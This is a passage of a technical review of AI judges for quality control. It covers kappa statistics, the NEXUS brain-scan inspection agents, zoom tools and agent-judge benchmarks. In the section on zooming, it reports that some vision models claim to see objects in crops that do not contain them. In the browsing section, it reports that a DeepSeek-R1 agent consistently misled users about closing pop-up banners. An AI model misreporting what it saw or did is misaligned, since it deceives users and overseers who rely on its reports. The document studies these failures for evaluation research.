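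Kappa can't show which explanation is correct. If one rater fails ten masks out of 100 and another fails the same ten plus ten more, they agree on 90 masks and kappa is 0.62. If two raters fail 15 masks each but have only ten in common, they also agree on 90, and kappa is 0.61. In the first pair, the second rater fails every mask they disagree on, as would happen if that rater were simply stricter. In the second pair, each rater fails five masks that the other passes, so a change of threshold would not make them agree. The two-by-two table shows this difference, which matters because a clearer rule may fix a threshold but won't help a rater who can't see the fault.

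### What "matching human raters" can mean

The most common standard for a judge is that it agrees with human raters as often as they agree with one another. *BrainTRACE* (2026) applies this standard to text. Two neuroradiologists and a language-model judge looked for critical errors in 60 steps of AI-written reasoning about brain tumours. Kappa between the neuroradiologists was 0.77, while the judge's kappa was 0.48 with one and 0.55 with the other, so the judge did not meet the standard.

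The detection rates imply that the judge flagged 15 steps, all of which both neuroradiologists had also flagged. The neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28 steps in total, including 11 that they agreed on and the judge missed. The judge disagreed with them only by not flagging steps that they had flagged, so it may just need a lower threshold for calling something critical. It may instead be unable to recognize some kinds of error, and testing it with a lower threshold would help to tell which explanation is right.

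This standard is easy to meet when raters agree poorly. On the laboratory's 338 raw scans, a judge could equal the two experts by reaching a kappa of 0.40 with each of them, even if many of its verdicts were wrong. Even a perfect judge may not score close to 1. When half the outputs are faulty, Gwet's formulas give a kappa of 0.64 for two raters who are each right 90 percent of the time, and a judge that is never wrong would reach only 0.80 with either of them.

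A judge can also be measured against an expert consensus, which cancels out some individual mistakes. Benhajali and colleagues took the most common label among their nine experts, choosing the worse label in a tie. Individual experts agreed with this consensus at a mean kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for pairs of experts. The 0.70 is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counted towards the consensus. The experts' mean kappa with a separate panel of 41 online volunteers was 0.61.

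The two standards are easy to mix up. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 against the expert panel would agree with the panel less than a typical expert does, even though 0.60 is higher than the experts' kappa of 0.54 with each other. The volunteer panel reached 0.76 with the expert panel, even though its members needed no knowledge of brain anatomy. So matching a consensus doesn't require expertise if there are enough votes to combine.

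A reference based on one expert is less stable. The laboratory used its senior expert's verdicts as the standard for trainees. The expert rated the scans in two sessions, then looked a third time at those where the two verdicts differed. Yet the expert passed 13 of the 33 raw scans that both experts had earlier called clear failures. A judge that kept to the original verdicts would have disagreed with the new standard on all 13.

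The remaining standard is whether raters find true faults. Chen and colleagues added faults to existing data, but researchers can also create them during the scan. *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* describes the MR-ART dataset, which contains scans of 148 adults who lay still for one scan and nodded on cue during two others. *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions* reports that repeated visual ratings of these scans were very consistent, but some scans with deliberate nodding still received a motion score of zero. Such a score can be correct, because a person can nod without spoiling the image, but it shows that consistent ratings are not a reliable record of whether someone moved.

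People can be good at finding faults when the check suits the fault. *Clinical validation of the normalized mutual information method* tested visual inspection on CT and MRI scans used to plan radiotherapy, which had been deliberately misaligned. Inspection with a step-by-step protocol caught all 24 shifts and 16 of 17 rotations, but it also produced 28 false detections, most of them of errors no larger than 1 millimetre or 1 degree. An agreement coefficient between two observers would not have shown how many misalignments were caught or how many detections were false.

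Raters who agree may also have missed the same faults. In *Automated quality control of small animal MR neuroimaging data*, experts confirmed few of the scans that software had flagged. The researchers found that some serious artifacts were in slices or time points the experts had not seen. A software flag doesn't prove there is a fault either. But a judge that found those artifacts would have agreed less with the experts, just as correct judgments lowered agreement for Chen and colleagues' software.

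## How does an agent inspect an output with visual tools?

Experts checking animal scans missed artifacts in slices they had not seen. An agent judge can miss artifacts in the same way, because it can only examine the images that software renders for it. NEXUS describes such an inspection in detail.

### One inspection in NEXUS

NEXUS divides its work among several agents that run on the language model GPT-5.2. A supervisor plans the study, a processing agent runs the imaging software, and a quality-control agent checks the results. The quality-control agent writes code that calls ready-made inspection functions, which pass each picture to a separate vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the agent does not look at the pictures itself.

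When the processing agent has stripped the skull from a small sample of scans, for example, it sends the file locations to the supervisor, which passes them to the quality-control agent because the agents cannot communicate directly. If a location is missing, the quality-control agent has to stop and ask for it. In one run on ADNI, it finished the skull-stripping check, then asked which files held the tissue maps and the aligned scans. Guessing would have been risky because a picture drawn from the wrong file can look like a processing failure.

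With so few scans, the agent has all of them inspected visually. (In a full dataset, it first computes metrics and sends on only the most unusual cases.) An inspection function then draws a picture suited to the checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Raw structural scan | A grid of slices from the bottom of the brain to the top |
| Skull stripping | Nine slices from three directions, with the mask's edge in red |
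| Tissue segmentation | Nine slices, with lines in three colours for the mask and the boundaries between tissues |
| Alignment to a template | Nine slices of the person's aligned scan, with the template's outlines in red |
| Raw functional scan | A grid of slices of the signal, averaged over the whole recording |

The coloured lines make the task easier because the model only has to check whether a line follows a visible edge, without needing the correct shape of this person's brain.

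The function sends Gemini the criteria, examples and zoom tool along with the picture. The criteria set the threshold, which the trainees lacked when they flagged 40 percent of registrations. The examples show what a phrase such as "too tight" means on a real scan. The zoom tool is for faults that fill only a few pixels of one tile. Han and colleagues compared inspection with and without the tool, and verdicts generally agreed better with human raters when the model could zoom.

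To zoom, the model writes code that selects a rectangle of the image. It then notes what the enlarged crop shows before cropping again or deciding. Google has built a similar loop into Gemini 3 Flash. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*, Gemini can also rotate or annotate images by writing code, though not every feature works automatically. In NEXUS, the model may zoom but doesn't have to, so some of its "agentic" inspections could be single looks.

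The function requires a reason only for a rejection, so an accepted scan comes back with no account of what the model examined. A missed fault is hard to trace without knowing whether the model enlarged that part of the scan.

### What the supervisor does with a verdict

The quality-control agent reports whose scans failed and at which step. The supervisor can then exclude those people or change the processing, and in the same ADNI run it did both. Of ten sample scans, one failed at skull stripping and another at tissue segmentation. The supervisor tried a different skull-stripping program, AFNI, and eight of the ten failed, mostly because AFNI cut away too much. The supervisor then went back to the first pipeline, ran it on scans from 157 people and excluded 13 whose results failed inspection, most of them for fragmented or noisy tissue maps.

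The verdicts on ten people decided which software was used for everyone. The gap between two failures and eight is probably too wide to be due to luck, provided the verdicts were right. An error that affects every picture is more dangerous than an occasional mistake because a larger sample would not correct it.

A run on ADHD-200 shows how this could happen. All ten sample scans from one pipeline failed at alignment to the template, with the same mismatch in size and position. The supervisor concluded that the alignment was systematically wrong and switched to another program. That conclusion may well have been right, but the scans would also appear to fail identically if the inspection function had drawn the outlines of the wrong template. Zooming in on the picture would not distinguish between these explanations, so someone would have to check the files.

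### What zooming can and cannot add

Models often receive a shrunken copy of a large picture. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole picture to about eight million pixels, whereas an 8K photograph has about 33 million. Small print can disappear from the copy, and a crop from the original file restores it.

This probably helps less with brain-scan montages. A slice of a structural scan is typically about 256 by 256 pixels, so a montage of nine slices has roughly 0.6 million pixels, and the model may well receive all of them at the start.

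Zooming can't reveal a fault that falls between the montage's nine slices. As a rough estimate, if the brain is 150 millimetres across in each direction and the montage has three well-spaced slices per direction, a fault 5 millimetres wide has a 10 percent chance of crossing a slice in any one direction and about a 27 percent chance of appearing anywhere in the montage. For a fault 20 millimetres wide, the chance of appearing is about 78 percent. Real faults are not scattered at random, as this estimate assumes, but the montage would probably still miss most small ones. The agent can't write its own code to draw more slices, because its instructions restrict it to the inspection functions provided.

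A functional scan is a series of brain images, but the raw functional picture shows only their average. If someone jerks their head for a few seconds in a long recording, the average may barely change. NEXUS also computes how far the head moved, so its metrics may flag the scan. But the final verdict comes from the visual inspection, and the model may pass the scan because the movement hardly shows in the picture.

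### Judges that call measuring programs

Cropping is only one kind of visual tool. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) also covers tools that turn a picture into text, for instance by reading printed labels, and tools that mark up a picture to support reasoning. Some judges of image quality use specialised programs to take measurements that a language model makes poorly.

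*AgenticIQA* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses one vision-language model in three roles. As planner, the model determines whether the question is about the whole picture or one object, and whether the user has named a fault, such as blur, or wants the system to look for faults. As executor, it grades each fault from "none" to "extreme" and picks a classical image-quality program suited to measuring it. A fitted curve converts the programs' scores to a common scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). As summarizer, the model checks whether it has enough evidence to answer and, if not, returns the task to the planner for a new plan.

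The final score combines the programs' measurements with the model's own impression. Let m be the programs' mean score and p(c) the probability that the model gives to quality level c. Each level gets a weight a(c) that falls off with its distance from m:

- a(c) = exp(−(m − c)²) / Σⱼ exp(−(m − j)²)
- score = Σ a(c) · p(c) · c, summed over the five levels

Suppose the programs average 4 ("good") and the model gives 60 percent to "good" and 20 percent each to "fair" and "excellent". Both sources put the most weight on "good", but the formula gives 1.70, between "bad" and "poor", because the products a(c) · p(c) add up to only 0.43. Dividing by that sum gives 4.0, so the published formula seems to lack a final rescaling step.

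Averaging scores is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a pass or fail verdict. If three programs return 1, 5 and 5, their mean is 3.7, close to "good", even though the fault behind the 1 may make the picture useless. NEXUS avoids this by keeping its checks separate and rejecting a person who fails any of them.

In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues give the judge written reports and scores instead. Their system, AutoRater, judges AI-generated pictures and edited photographs with the help of six specialist models. One lists the objects in a picture, for example, and another compares the faces before and after an edit. The vision-language model reads the reports alongside the picture before giving its verdict. It can receive every available report or choose the specialists for each case itself.

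More reports did not always help. On 444 pairs of photo edits, the researchers measured how often the judge preferred the same edit as people did:

| Judge | No reports | All reports | Judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 66.7% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |

Neither model gained from choosing its own specialists, and the stronger model did worse with all the reports than with none. In one case, GPT-4o chose the wrong edit until the face-comparison model's report showed which edit had preserved the person's identity. When Do and colleagues added the other reports, GPT-4o chose the wrong edit again.

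The specialists helped more with scoring single pictures than with choosing between two. When GPT-4o had all their reports, its correlation with human scores rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on one set of generated images and from 0.72 to 0.80 on another. Do and colleagues suggest that the specialists helped more with scoring because one of them was trained to score image quality, while none of the six was built to choose between two pictures.

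### A judge that writes its own questions

*VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) uses questions to direct the model's attention when judging AI-generated videos. One agent looks at the video and the user's request, then writes questions about whether the video matches the request, looks right and, if the user supplied a reference image, stays true to that image. A second agent answers each question with a score from 0 to 100. A third uses the low-scoring answers to rewrite the request, and the video generator produces a new video from it.

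This has an advantage over a fixed checklist, which may not cover an unusual fault. But the first agent has to write the right question. If it misses a hand with six fingers and writes questions only about the lighting, the second agent may never score the hand.

Repeated rewriting can also drift from what the user wanted. To prevent this, another model rates every version against the original request, again from 0 to 100, and the system keeps the highest-rated video. It stops when a video reaches a target score or when several rounds bring no real improvement. The rating model is told to reply with only a number, so a single-look judge makes the final choice.

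On a benchmark of 1,400 requests, the video generator scored an average of 41.9 percent alone and 53.5 percent with VQQA. Generating five videos and having the same vision-language model pick the best gave 47.3 percent. The comparison shows that VQQA's whole loop improves videos, but it is weaker evidence of the quality of the verdicts, because rewriting the request may account for much of the gain.

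### Do models use what they zoom into?

All of this assumes that a model's next step depends on what the tool returns. Zhao and colleagues tested this on V*, a set of questions about details of small objects in large photographs, such as the colour of a cart. Each photograph comes with a box marking the object. The researchers let a model run until its first crop, then replaced that crop with one centred on the object, a random crop without the object, or a plain grey or black image. A second model then judged whether the first model's next response treated the object as visible.

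They tested three published models and their own, FaithTwI, all built on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the share of wrong responses for each kind of replacement:

| Model | Object shown, response denies it | Random crop, response claims it | Grey image, response claims it | Black image, response claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
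| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes almost always answered that the object was present, even when shown a black rectangle. CodeV usually answered that the object was absent, even when it was in the middle of the crop. Both performed at about chance level when distinguishing crops that contained the object from random ones.

Four people checked a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them. On the replaced images, the automatic verdicts matched theirs 95.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. When DeepEyes and PixelReasoner chose a crop themselves and missed the object, they still claimed to see it more than 90 percent of the time, so the failures were not just a reaction to strange inputs.

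On 88 percent of questions, DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before its first crop arrived, and its final answer was the same in 95 percent of those cases. Early answers are a weaker explanation for the other models' errors, since PixelReasoner answered early on 22 percent of questions and CodeV on 8 percent.

The swap affected only the first crop, and the scores cover only the response that followed. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, had already measured the effect on final answers by replacing every crop in a run with one from elsewhere in the picture. These are the shares of V* questions that six open models answered correctly:

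| Model | No tools | Real crops | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| PixelReasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The crops make practically no difference to DeepEyes. The last three models clearly respond to them, but the drop in their accuracy overstates how much they depend on them. This is because these models often detected that a crop was wrong and requested another until they ran out of turns, which happened in 85 percent of Mini-o3's runs. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below the level with real crops.

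Most crops may be unnecessary even for a model that responds to them. In 71 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs, either the model was nearly certain of the right answer before it zoomed, or no crop shifted its preference for that answer by even one percentage point more than an irrelevant crop would have. The first case was more common for this model, and it is fairly harmless because an unnecessary check wastes time without changing a correct answer.

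Training may explain why some models ignore their crops. DeepEyes's training rewards correct final answers, so a model that can answer from the whole picture loses no reward by misreading the crop. When Zhao and colleagues repeated this training, the model's accuracy without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while its rate of false claims about crops that didn't contain the object rose from 51.7 to 100 percent.

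FaithTwI first trains the model on about 1,000 worked examples, including some in which the first zoom misses and the next one corrects it. Later training favours questions that the model answers better when it is given the right crop. The worked examples seem to matter most for reading crops correctly. Without them, false claims on random crops rose from 2.2 to 96.3 percent. Removing both the question selection and a reward for answering without tools when possible raised them only to 7.4 percent.

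A brain-scan judge that behaved like DeepEyes would report missing cortex wherever it already suspected it, and the enlarged crop would make the guess look as if it were based on evidence. One that behaved like CodeV could enlarge a spot where the mask really does cut off cortex and still pass the mask. Neither team tested Gemini 3 Flash, the model NEXUS uses, so these results don't show whether NEXUS has either problem. NEXUS agrees better with human raters when it can zoom, but that doesn't settle the question, because zooming also gives the model extra turns to reason. Swapping crops would be a more direct test, and it needs no access to the model's internals. When the model tries to enlarge a suspicious corner, the software could return a well-masked part of the same scan, and the researchers could see whether the verdict changes.

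## Does looking again beat a single look on other kinds of output?

When the model in NEXUS could zoom, its verdicts on brain scans generally agreed better with human raters' verdicts. Researchers have made similar comparisons on code, web searches, office documents, phone apps and generated images. Extra checks usually helped when they gave the judge new information, but simply adding more pictures sometimes made its verdicts worse.

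Many of these comparisons change both the model and what it can look at. If an agent judge built on a strong model beats a single-look judge built on a weak one, the tools may have contributed nothing. The most useful experiments therefore keep the same model and change only what it can look at, but there are fewer of them.

### The first test, on code

Zhuge and colleagues' 2024 study of coding agents also compared their agent judge with a single-look judge and with people. The table shows how often each set of verdicts on the three coding systems (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands) matched the consensus that the experts reached by debate. The rows for experts use the verdicts they gave before debating:

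| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-look judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The agent judge did about as well as a single expert. It may have done slightly better than the table suggests, because each expert helped form the consensus and the agent judge did not.

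These agreement rates are not corrected for chance. The experts found that MetaGPT had met only 22 percent of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement unmet would have agreed with them 78 percent of the time. Zhuge and colleagues warn that their agreement rates can mislead for this reason, but they don't report kappa.

Correcting for chance agreement makes the agent judge's advantage over the single-look judge look larger. The published pass rates are enough to calculate kappa, which makes this correction. For OpenHands, the consensus passed 42.9 percent of requirements and the single-look judge passed 11.5 percent, so chance agreement was 0.55 and kappa was only 0.11. The agent judge passed 42.6 percent and had a kappa of 0.80. For GPT-Pilot, kappa was 0.25 for the single-look judge and 0.68 for the agent judge. For MetaGPT, it was 0.52 for the single-look judge and 0.68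 for the agent judge.

Most of that advantage seems to come from finding and opening the right file. Zhuge and colleagues added the agent judge's parts one at a time and tested it on OpenHands' work. With only the part that asks the model for a verdict, the judge matched the consensus on 65.0 percent of requirements. Agreement rose to 76.0 percent with a map of the project, 82.2 percent when the judge could also read files, and 90.4 percent when it could also locate the file a requirement refers to. Searching the log of OpenHands' actions did not raise agreement further in this test.

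Giving the single-look judge more material was less reliable. When the researchers supplied carefully collected logs, its agreement rose by about 10 points for OpenHands and 7 for GPT-Pilot, but fell by 15 for MetaGPT. The agent judge's agreement changed by less than 4 points in each case. The agent judge took about two hours to judge everything, compared with 11 minutes for the single-look judge, though both cost roughly $30.

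### The same model with and without tools

Later researchers tested agent judges on more varied work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 recorded attempts by AI agents at 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, working with files or databases, or editing PowerPoint, Word or Excel documents. The judge had to decide whether each attempt was correct.

The judge had only the record of the attempt unless it was given tools, which let it open web pages or inspect a live copy of the computer as the attempt had left it. Shi and colleagues scored the verdicts by F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attempts passed by the judge that really succeeded and the share of successful attempts that the judge passed.

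Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, from 64.5 to 77.3. The researchers also tried four other models on three of the seven groups of tasks, and scores improved in 11 of those 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

The choice of model mattered as much as the tools. Shi and colleagues write that their agent judges consistently outperform the best single-look judges, but in their results Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them. Someone who compared only those two judges might conclude that tools were useless or even harmful.

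F1 is also an awkward measure for quality control, because it gives no credit for correctly failing bad work. Half of the office attempts were successful, so a judge that passed them all would have an F1 of 66.7. Without tools, GPT-5 mini scored below this for all three office programs. Detection and false-fail rates, which follow from the error rates that Shi and colleagues publish, show more clearly what the tools changed:

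| Task | GPT-5 mini: detection rate | GPT-5 mini: false-fail rate | DeepSeek: detection rate | DeepSeek: false-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 86% → 84% | 67% → 29% | 89% → 89% | 54% → 21% |
| Word | 61% → 72% | 56% → 28% | 61% → 72% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 63% → 91% | 35% → 25% | 67% → 81% | 28% → 21% |
| Files | 58% → 62% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 51% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 54% → 65% | 26% → 29% | 30% → 43% | 11% → 6% |

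Each cell gives the figure without tools, then the figure with them. On PowerPoint tasks, judges with tools caught about as many failures as judges without them but rejected good work far less often, presumably because they could confirm that the slides were right. On Excel tasks, judges with tools missed fewer failures and rejected good work less often.

The results on the file tasks are more worrying for anyone who needs to catch faults. DeepSeek could open any of the files but still approved about half of the failed attempts, as it had without tools. Its F1 on these tasks rose from 60.3 to 72.6 almost entirely because it stopped rejecting good work.

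Some of these groups are small. There are only 24 Word attempts, for example, and DeepSeek's scores on them varied a lot across three runs. The overall improvement is better established than any single result in the table.

Scripts produced the correct verdicts for the file, database and office tasks by comparing the result with what the task required, and people checked those verdicts. AJ-Bench therefore measures whether the judge is right on these tasks, not whether it agrees with raters.

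### An agent judge and two developers

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) examined agreement. They collected real requests that people had made to coding agents and had judges assess the software that agents produced in response. The judging system reads the source code, runs the program, tries its controls and takes screenshots, then grades 11 aspects of the software as 0, 1 or 2. It repeats the whole process three times and averages the grades.

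Two developers independently graded 56 of the same outputs. The table compares their kappa with each other and the judge's average kappa with the two of them, for six of the aspects and for the weighted mean of all 11:

| Aspect | Two developers | Judge and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code runs | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Use of time and memory | 0.41 | −0.01 |
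| Presentation of information | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Meeting the request | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Weighted mean of all 11 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The judge agreed with the developers less than the developers agreed with each other on all 11 aspects, although the difference for architecture was tiny. This was true even though the researchers had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its grades closer to a human reference.

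The judge graded interface and interaction differently from human raters even though it could look at the rendered screens and use the controls, which gave it much of the evidence a person would use. Vision is probably not its only weakness, because the gap was slightly larger for use of time and memory, which it assessed from the source code alone.

Shi and colleagues put more weight on the simpler question of whether an aspect deserved a grade above 0. The judge agreed with the human reference on this 93.0 percent of the time, and the developers 92.9 percent. Shi and colleagues take this as support for replacing some human assessment. But these figures are not corrected for chance and treat grades of 1 and 2 as the same, so a judge that never gives a 0 could also score well.

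The study did not test a single-look judge on the 56 outputs, so running the software may have improved the judge's grades a great deal from an even lower starting point. The results show only that extensive checking did not bring the judge up to the level of human agreement.

### Comparisons that also change the model

You and colleagues put eight judges side by side in the November 2026 revision of their survey. Each judge had to pick the better of two written answers, on three standard tests. Five of the judges carry out some kind of explicit check first, while the other three reason at length about the two answers without any outside help. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

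| Judge | Explicit checks? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

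TIR-Judge, which uses tools as it reasons, came first on two of the tests. But on RM-Bench, the other four judges that run checks all did worse than the three that don't. You et al. conclude that agent judges are not uniformly better.

The table can't show whether tools help a given model, because the judges use different models with different training. Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent are both built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but the table has no row for Qwen3-8B judging alone. The three judges without checks were trained specifically to compare answers, which may help more than a tool on tests of this kind.

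The tests also give an agent judge less to find, because it already has both answers and a capable model can often choose between them by reasoning. In AJ-Bench, by contrast, a record of clicks in Excel may not show what the spreadsheet now contains. You and colleagues similarly argue that fixed pairs of answers only partly capture the value of seeking evidence. The pairs in these tests are all text, so the results provide little evidence on whether a judge benefits from looking at an image again.

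### When more pictures don't help

Although AJ-Bench includes office software with windows and menus, the improvements for those tasks in its main results came from text. The judge received an accessibility tree, a written list of the items on the screen with their labels and contents, of the kind that screen-reading software uses. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues gave two models the list, screenshots or both. These are the F1 scores:

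| Task and model | List only | Screenshots only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint, GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 69.8 | 77.3 |
| PowerPoint, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| Word, GPT-5 mini | 72.2 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Word, Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
| Excel, GPT-5 mini | 81.9 | 82.9 | 92.3 |
| Excel, Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 85.7 | 90.0 |

For Word, both models did best with screenshots alone and worst with both kinds of evidence. For Excel, they did best with the combination. Shi and colleagues suggest that redundant information can distract the judge. That is plausible for Word, but the Excel results suggest the opposite, and with 24 attempts, a few different verdicts can change the score a lot.

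In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with recordings of web browsing. People submitted a task, watched two AI agents attempt it and voted for the better one or called a tie. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged 25 of these comparisons. It agreed with the original vote on 79 percent of them when it read only the agents' written traces, which list each step and its goal. Adding screen recordings lowered agreement to 68 percent, and with recordings alone it was 48 percent.

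The drop from 79 to 68 percent amounts to about three contests out of 25, so it could be chance. The original vote was also an unstable standard. When other people judged the same contests, their majority choice matched it only 63 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4o's choice did with the recordings. Much of the disagreement was about ties. When the researchers required the new raters' majority to choose a winner, it matched the original vote every time.

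Agreement with voters may also be a poor guide to whether the judge should ignore the recordings, because the traces include the agents' own accounts of what they did, which can be false. One of the agents used DeepSeek-R1, a model that cannot see images, and Anupam and colleagues found that it consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners. A judge cannot easily notice this from the trace alone, but the recording contains the evidence, if the judge can interpret it.

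In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), the problem was how the judge combined its looks. The paper tested AI agents on a simulated iPhone with tasks such as ordering food and then messaging colleagues. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, received all the screenshots from an attempt, along with the agent's actions and final answer. On 128 attempts, its pass or fail verdicts matched people's 89 percent of the time (kappa 0.77).

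They also tried having the judge examine every screenshot separately. Each task had a list of criteria, and a criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it on any screenshot. This version wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole attempt at once. Its kappa with people was between 0.51 and 0.61.

The rule for combining the looks probably explains much of this. If the judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion on 2 percent of screenshots, and these mistakes are independent, it has about a 50 percent chance of making at least one over 34 screenshots. One is enough for the criterion to count as met. A single screenshot can also mislead, since an agent may add an item to a basket and remove it later.

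An agent judge for brain scans could have the opposite problem if it fails a mask whenever any crop looks doubtful. With twelve independent crops and a 2 percent false alarm rate per crop, it would fail about a fifth of good masks. To avoid this, the judge needs to weigh the crops together, for instance by checking a doubtful spot from another direction before rejecting the mask.

### A single look at the right detail

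A judge may not need tools if someone has already chosen what it should look at. *PROPS* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators keep objects consistent from one picture in a story to the next. In one example, someone replaces the plaque on a wall, and two shots later the generator has to draw the new plaque without a reminder of what it looks like.

To test this, the researchers made pairs of picture stories that differ only in the appearance of one object. The judge is Gemma-4, an open model. It sees a crop of each version of the object, along with the newly generated picture, and says whether the object in the picture matches the first crop, the second or neither. It then answers again with the crops swapped. The picture passes this check only if both answers name the right version. The judge also answers yes-or-no questions about whether the picture shows the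 action the story calls for. It has no tools and cannot ask for another view.

On this narrow task, a single-look judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. A person who didn't know the judge's answers labelled 240 cases and agreed with it on 86.2 percent (kappa 0.68). A second person labelled 77 of the same cases. On those 77, the two people agreed with each other 87.0 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with one of them 90.9 percent of the time and with the other 85.7 percent.

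The same model did badly when it had to find the relevant detail itself. The researchers showed it each generated picture first with the story it came from, then with the other version of the story, and asked for a score from 0 to 10 each time. It scored the correct story higher in only 57.7 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Hao and colleagues credit the better result to asking the model to choose between two crops. This changes both the picture and the question, and choosing between two options is easier than giving a score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the crops helped by themselves. Still, it shows that the setup of a single look can greatly affect the result, so a badly designed single-look judge is a weak baseline for testing an agent.

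The designers of this test knew in advance which object mattered. A judge of brain masks usually doesn't know where the fault is, or whether there is one. But if a skull-stripping program often cuts into the same part of the brain, the pipeline could always include an enlarged view of that part, and a single-look judge might then catch that fault as well as an agent would. An agent would still have an advantage with unexpected faults.

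### Finding the evidence and misreading it

Looking again cannot help a judge that doesn't understand what it finds. Shi and colleagues sorted the errors that DeepSeek made with tools in AJ-Bench. On office tasks, 60 to 67 percent of the errors came from misreading what a tool returned. On file tasks, about 56 percent did, and most of the rest came from reasoning badly from the right evidence. Failing to use a necessary tool caused at most about 22 percent of errors on any group of tasks.

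In one task, a coding agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The judge opened the right file and read hundreds of lines, but it focused on working out the effects of the agent's change and never checked the line that contained the bug. In another task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found that one copy of each file was still in the old folder, which violated the instructions. It considered the correct reading, then passed the work because it found the agent's reading "defensible".

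Shi and colleagues found that allowing more turns improved DeepSeek's scores, but more reasoning did not always help. When they raised the maximum number of turns from 1 to 32, DeepSeek improved on all four groups of tasks they tested, with the largest gains coming early. When they let it reason at length between turns, its average score barely changed, at 77.1 compared with 77.3 without the extra reasoning. GPT-5 mini had a higher average with a medium level of reasoning than with a low or high one.

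An extra look is therefore most likely to help when the first view lacks the deciding evidence and the model can recognise that evidence once it appears. Opening a spreadsheet to check for a formula meets both conditions. Enlarging a brain mask may not meet them, because the original grid may already show the fault clearly enough, or the model may be unable to tell missing cortex from a normal fold at any size. Researchers can test the two conditions separately by giving a single-look judge the best possible view of a known fault. If the judge still passes the mask, letting it search for that view is unlikely to help.

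## What does screening by metrics first do to reliability?

On a full dataset, NEXUS sends its vision-language model only the outputs with unusual metrics. An output fails only if the metrics flag it and the model then rejects it, so a faulty output with normal metrics passes without the model inspecting it. Han and colleagues found that this two-stage screening agreed better with human raters than metrics or visual inspection alone, but agreement can improve even when more faulty outputs get through.

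### How a screen picks its cases

Han and colleagues use one of two rules, depending on the checkpoint. One is based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of a group's values. By convention, a value is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this width above or below the middle half. For example, if the middle half of brain masks have volumes between 1,300 and 1,500 millilitres, the interquartile range is 200 millilitres, and the rule flags masks under 1,000 or over 1,800 millilitres.

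The other rule flags a fixed share of the group, such as the worst 15 percent on each metric. It always gives the model something to inspect, even if every output is good, but it limits how many faults the model can find. If 40 masks out of 100 are faulty and the screen flags 15, at least 25 faulty masks pass without inspection.

NEXUS screens skull stripping by brain volume, tissue segmentation by the volume of each tissue, and alignment by measures of similarity to the template. It screens each step separately, so if a person has unusual tissue volumes but an ordinary brain volume, the model receives the picture for checking the tissue map but not the one for checking the brain mask.

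### Why detection rates multiply

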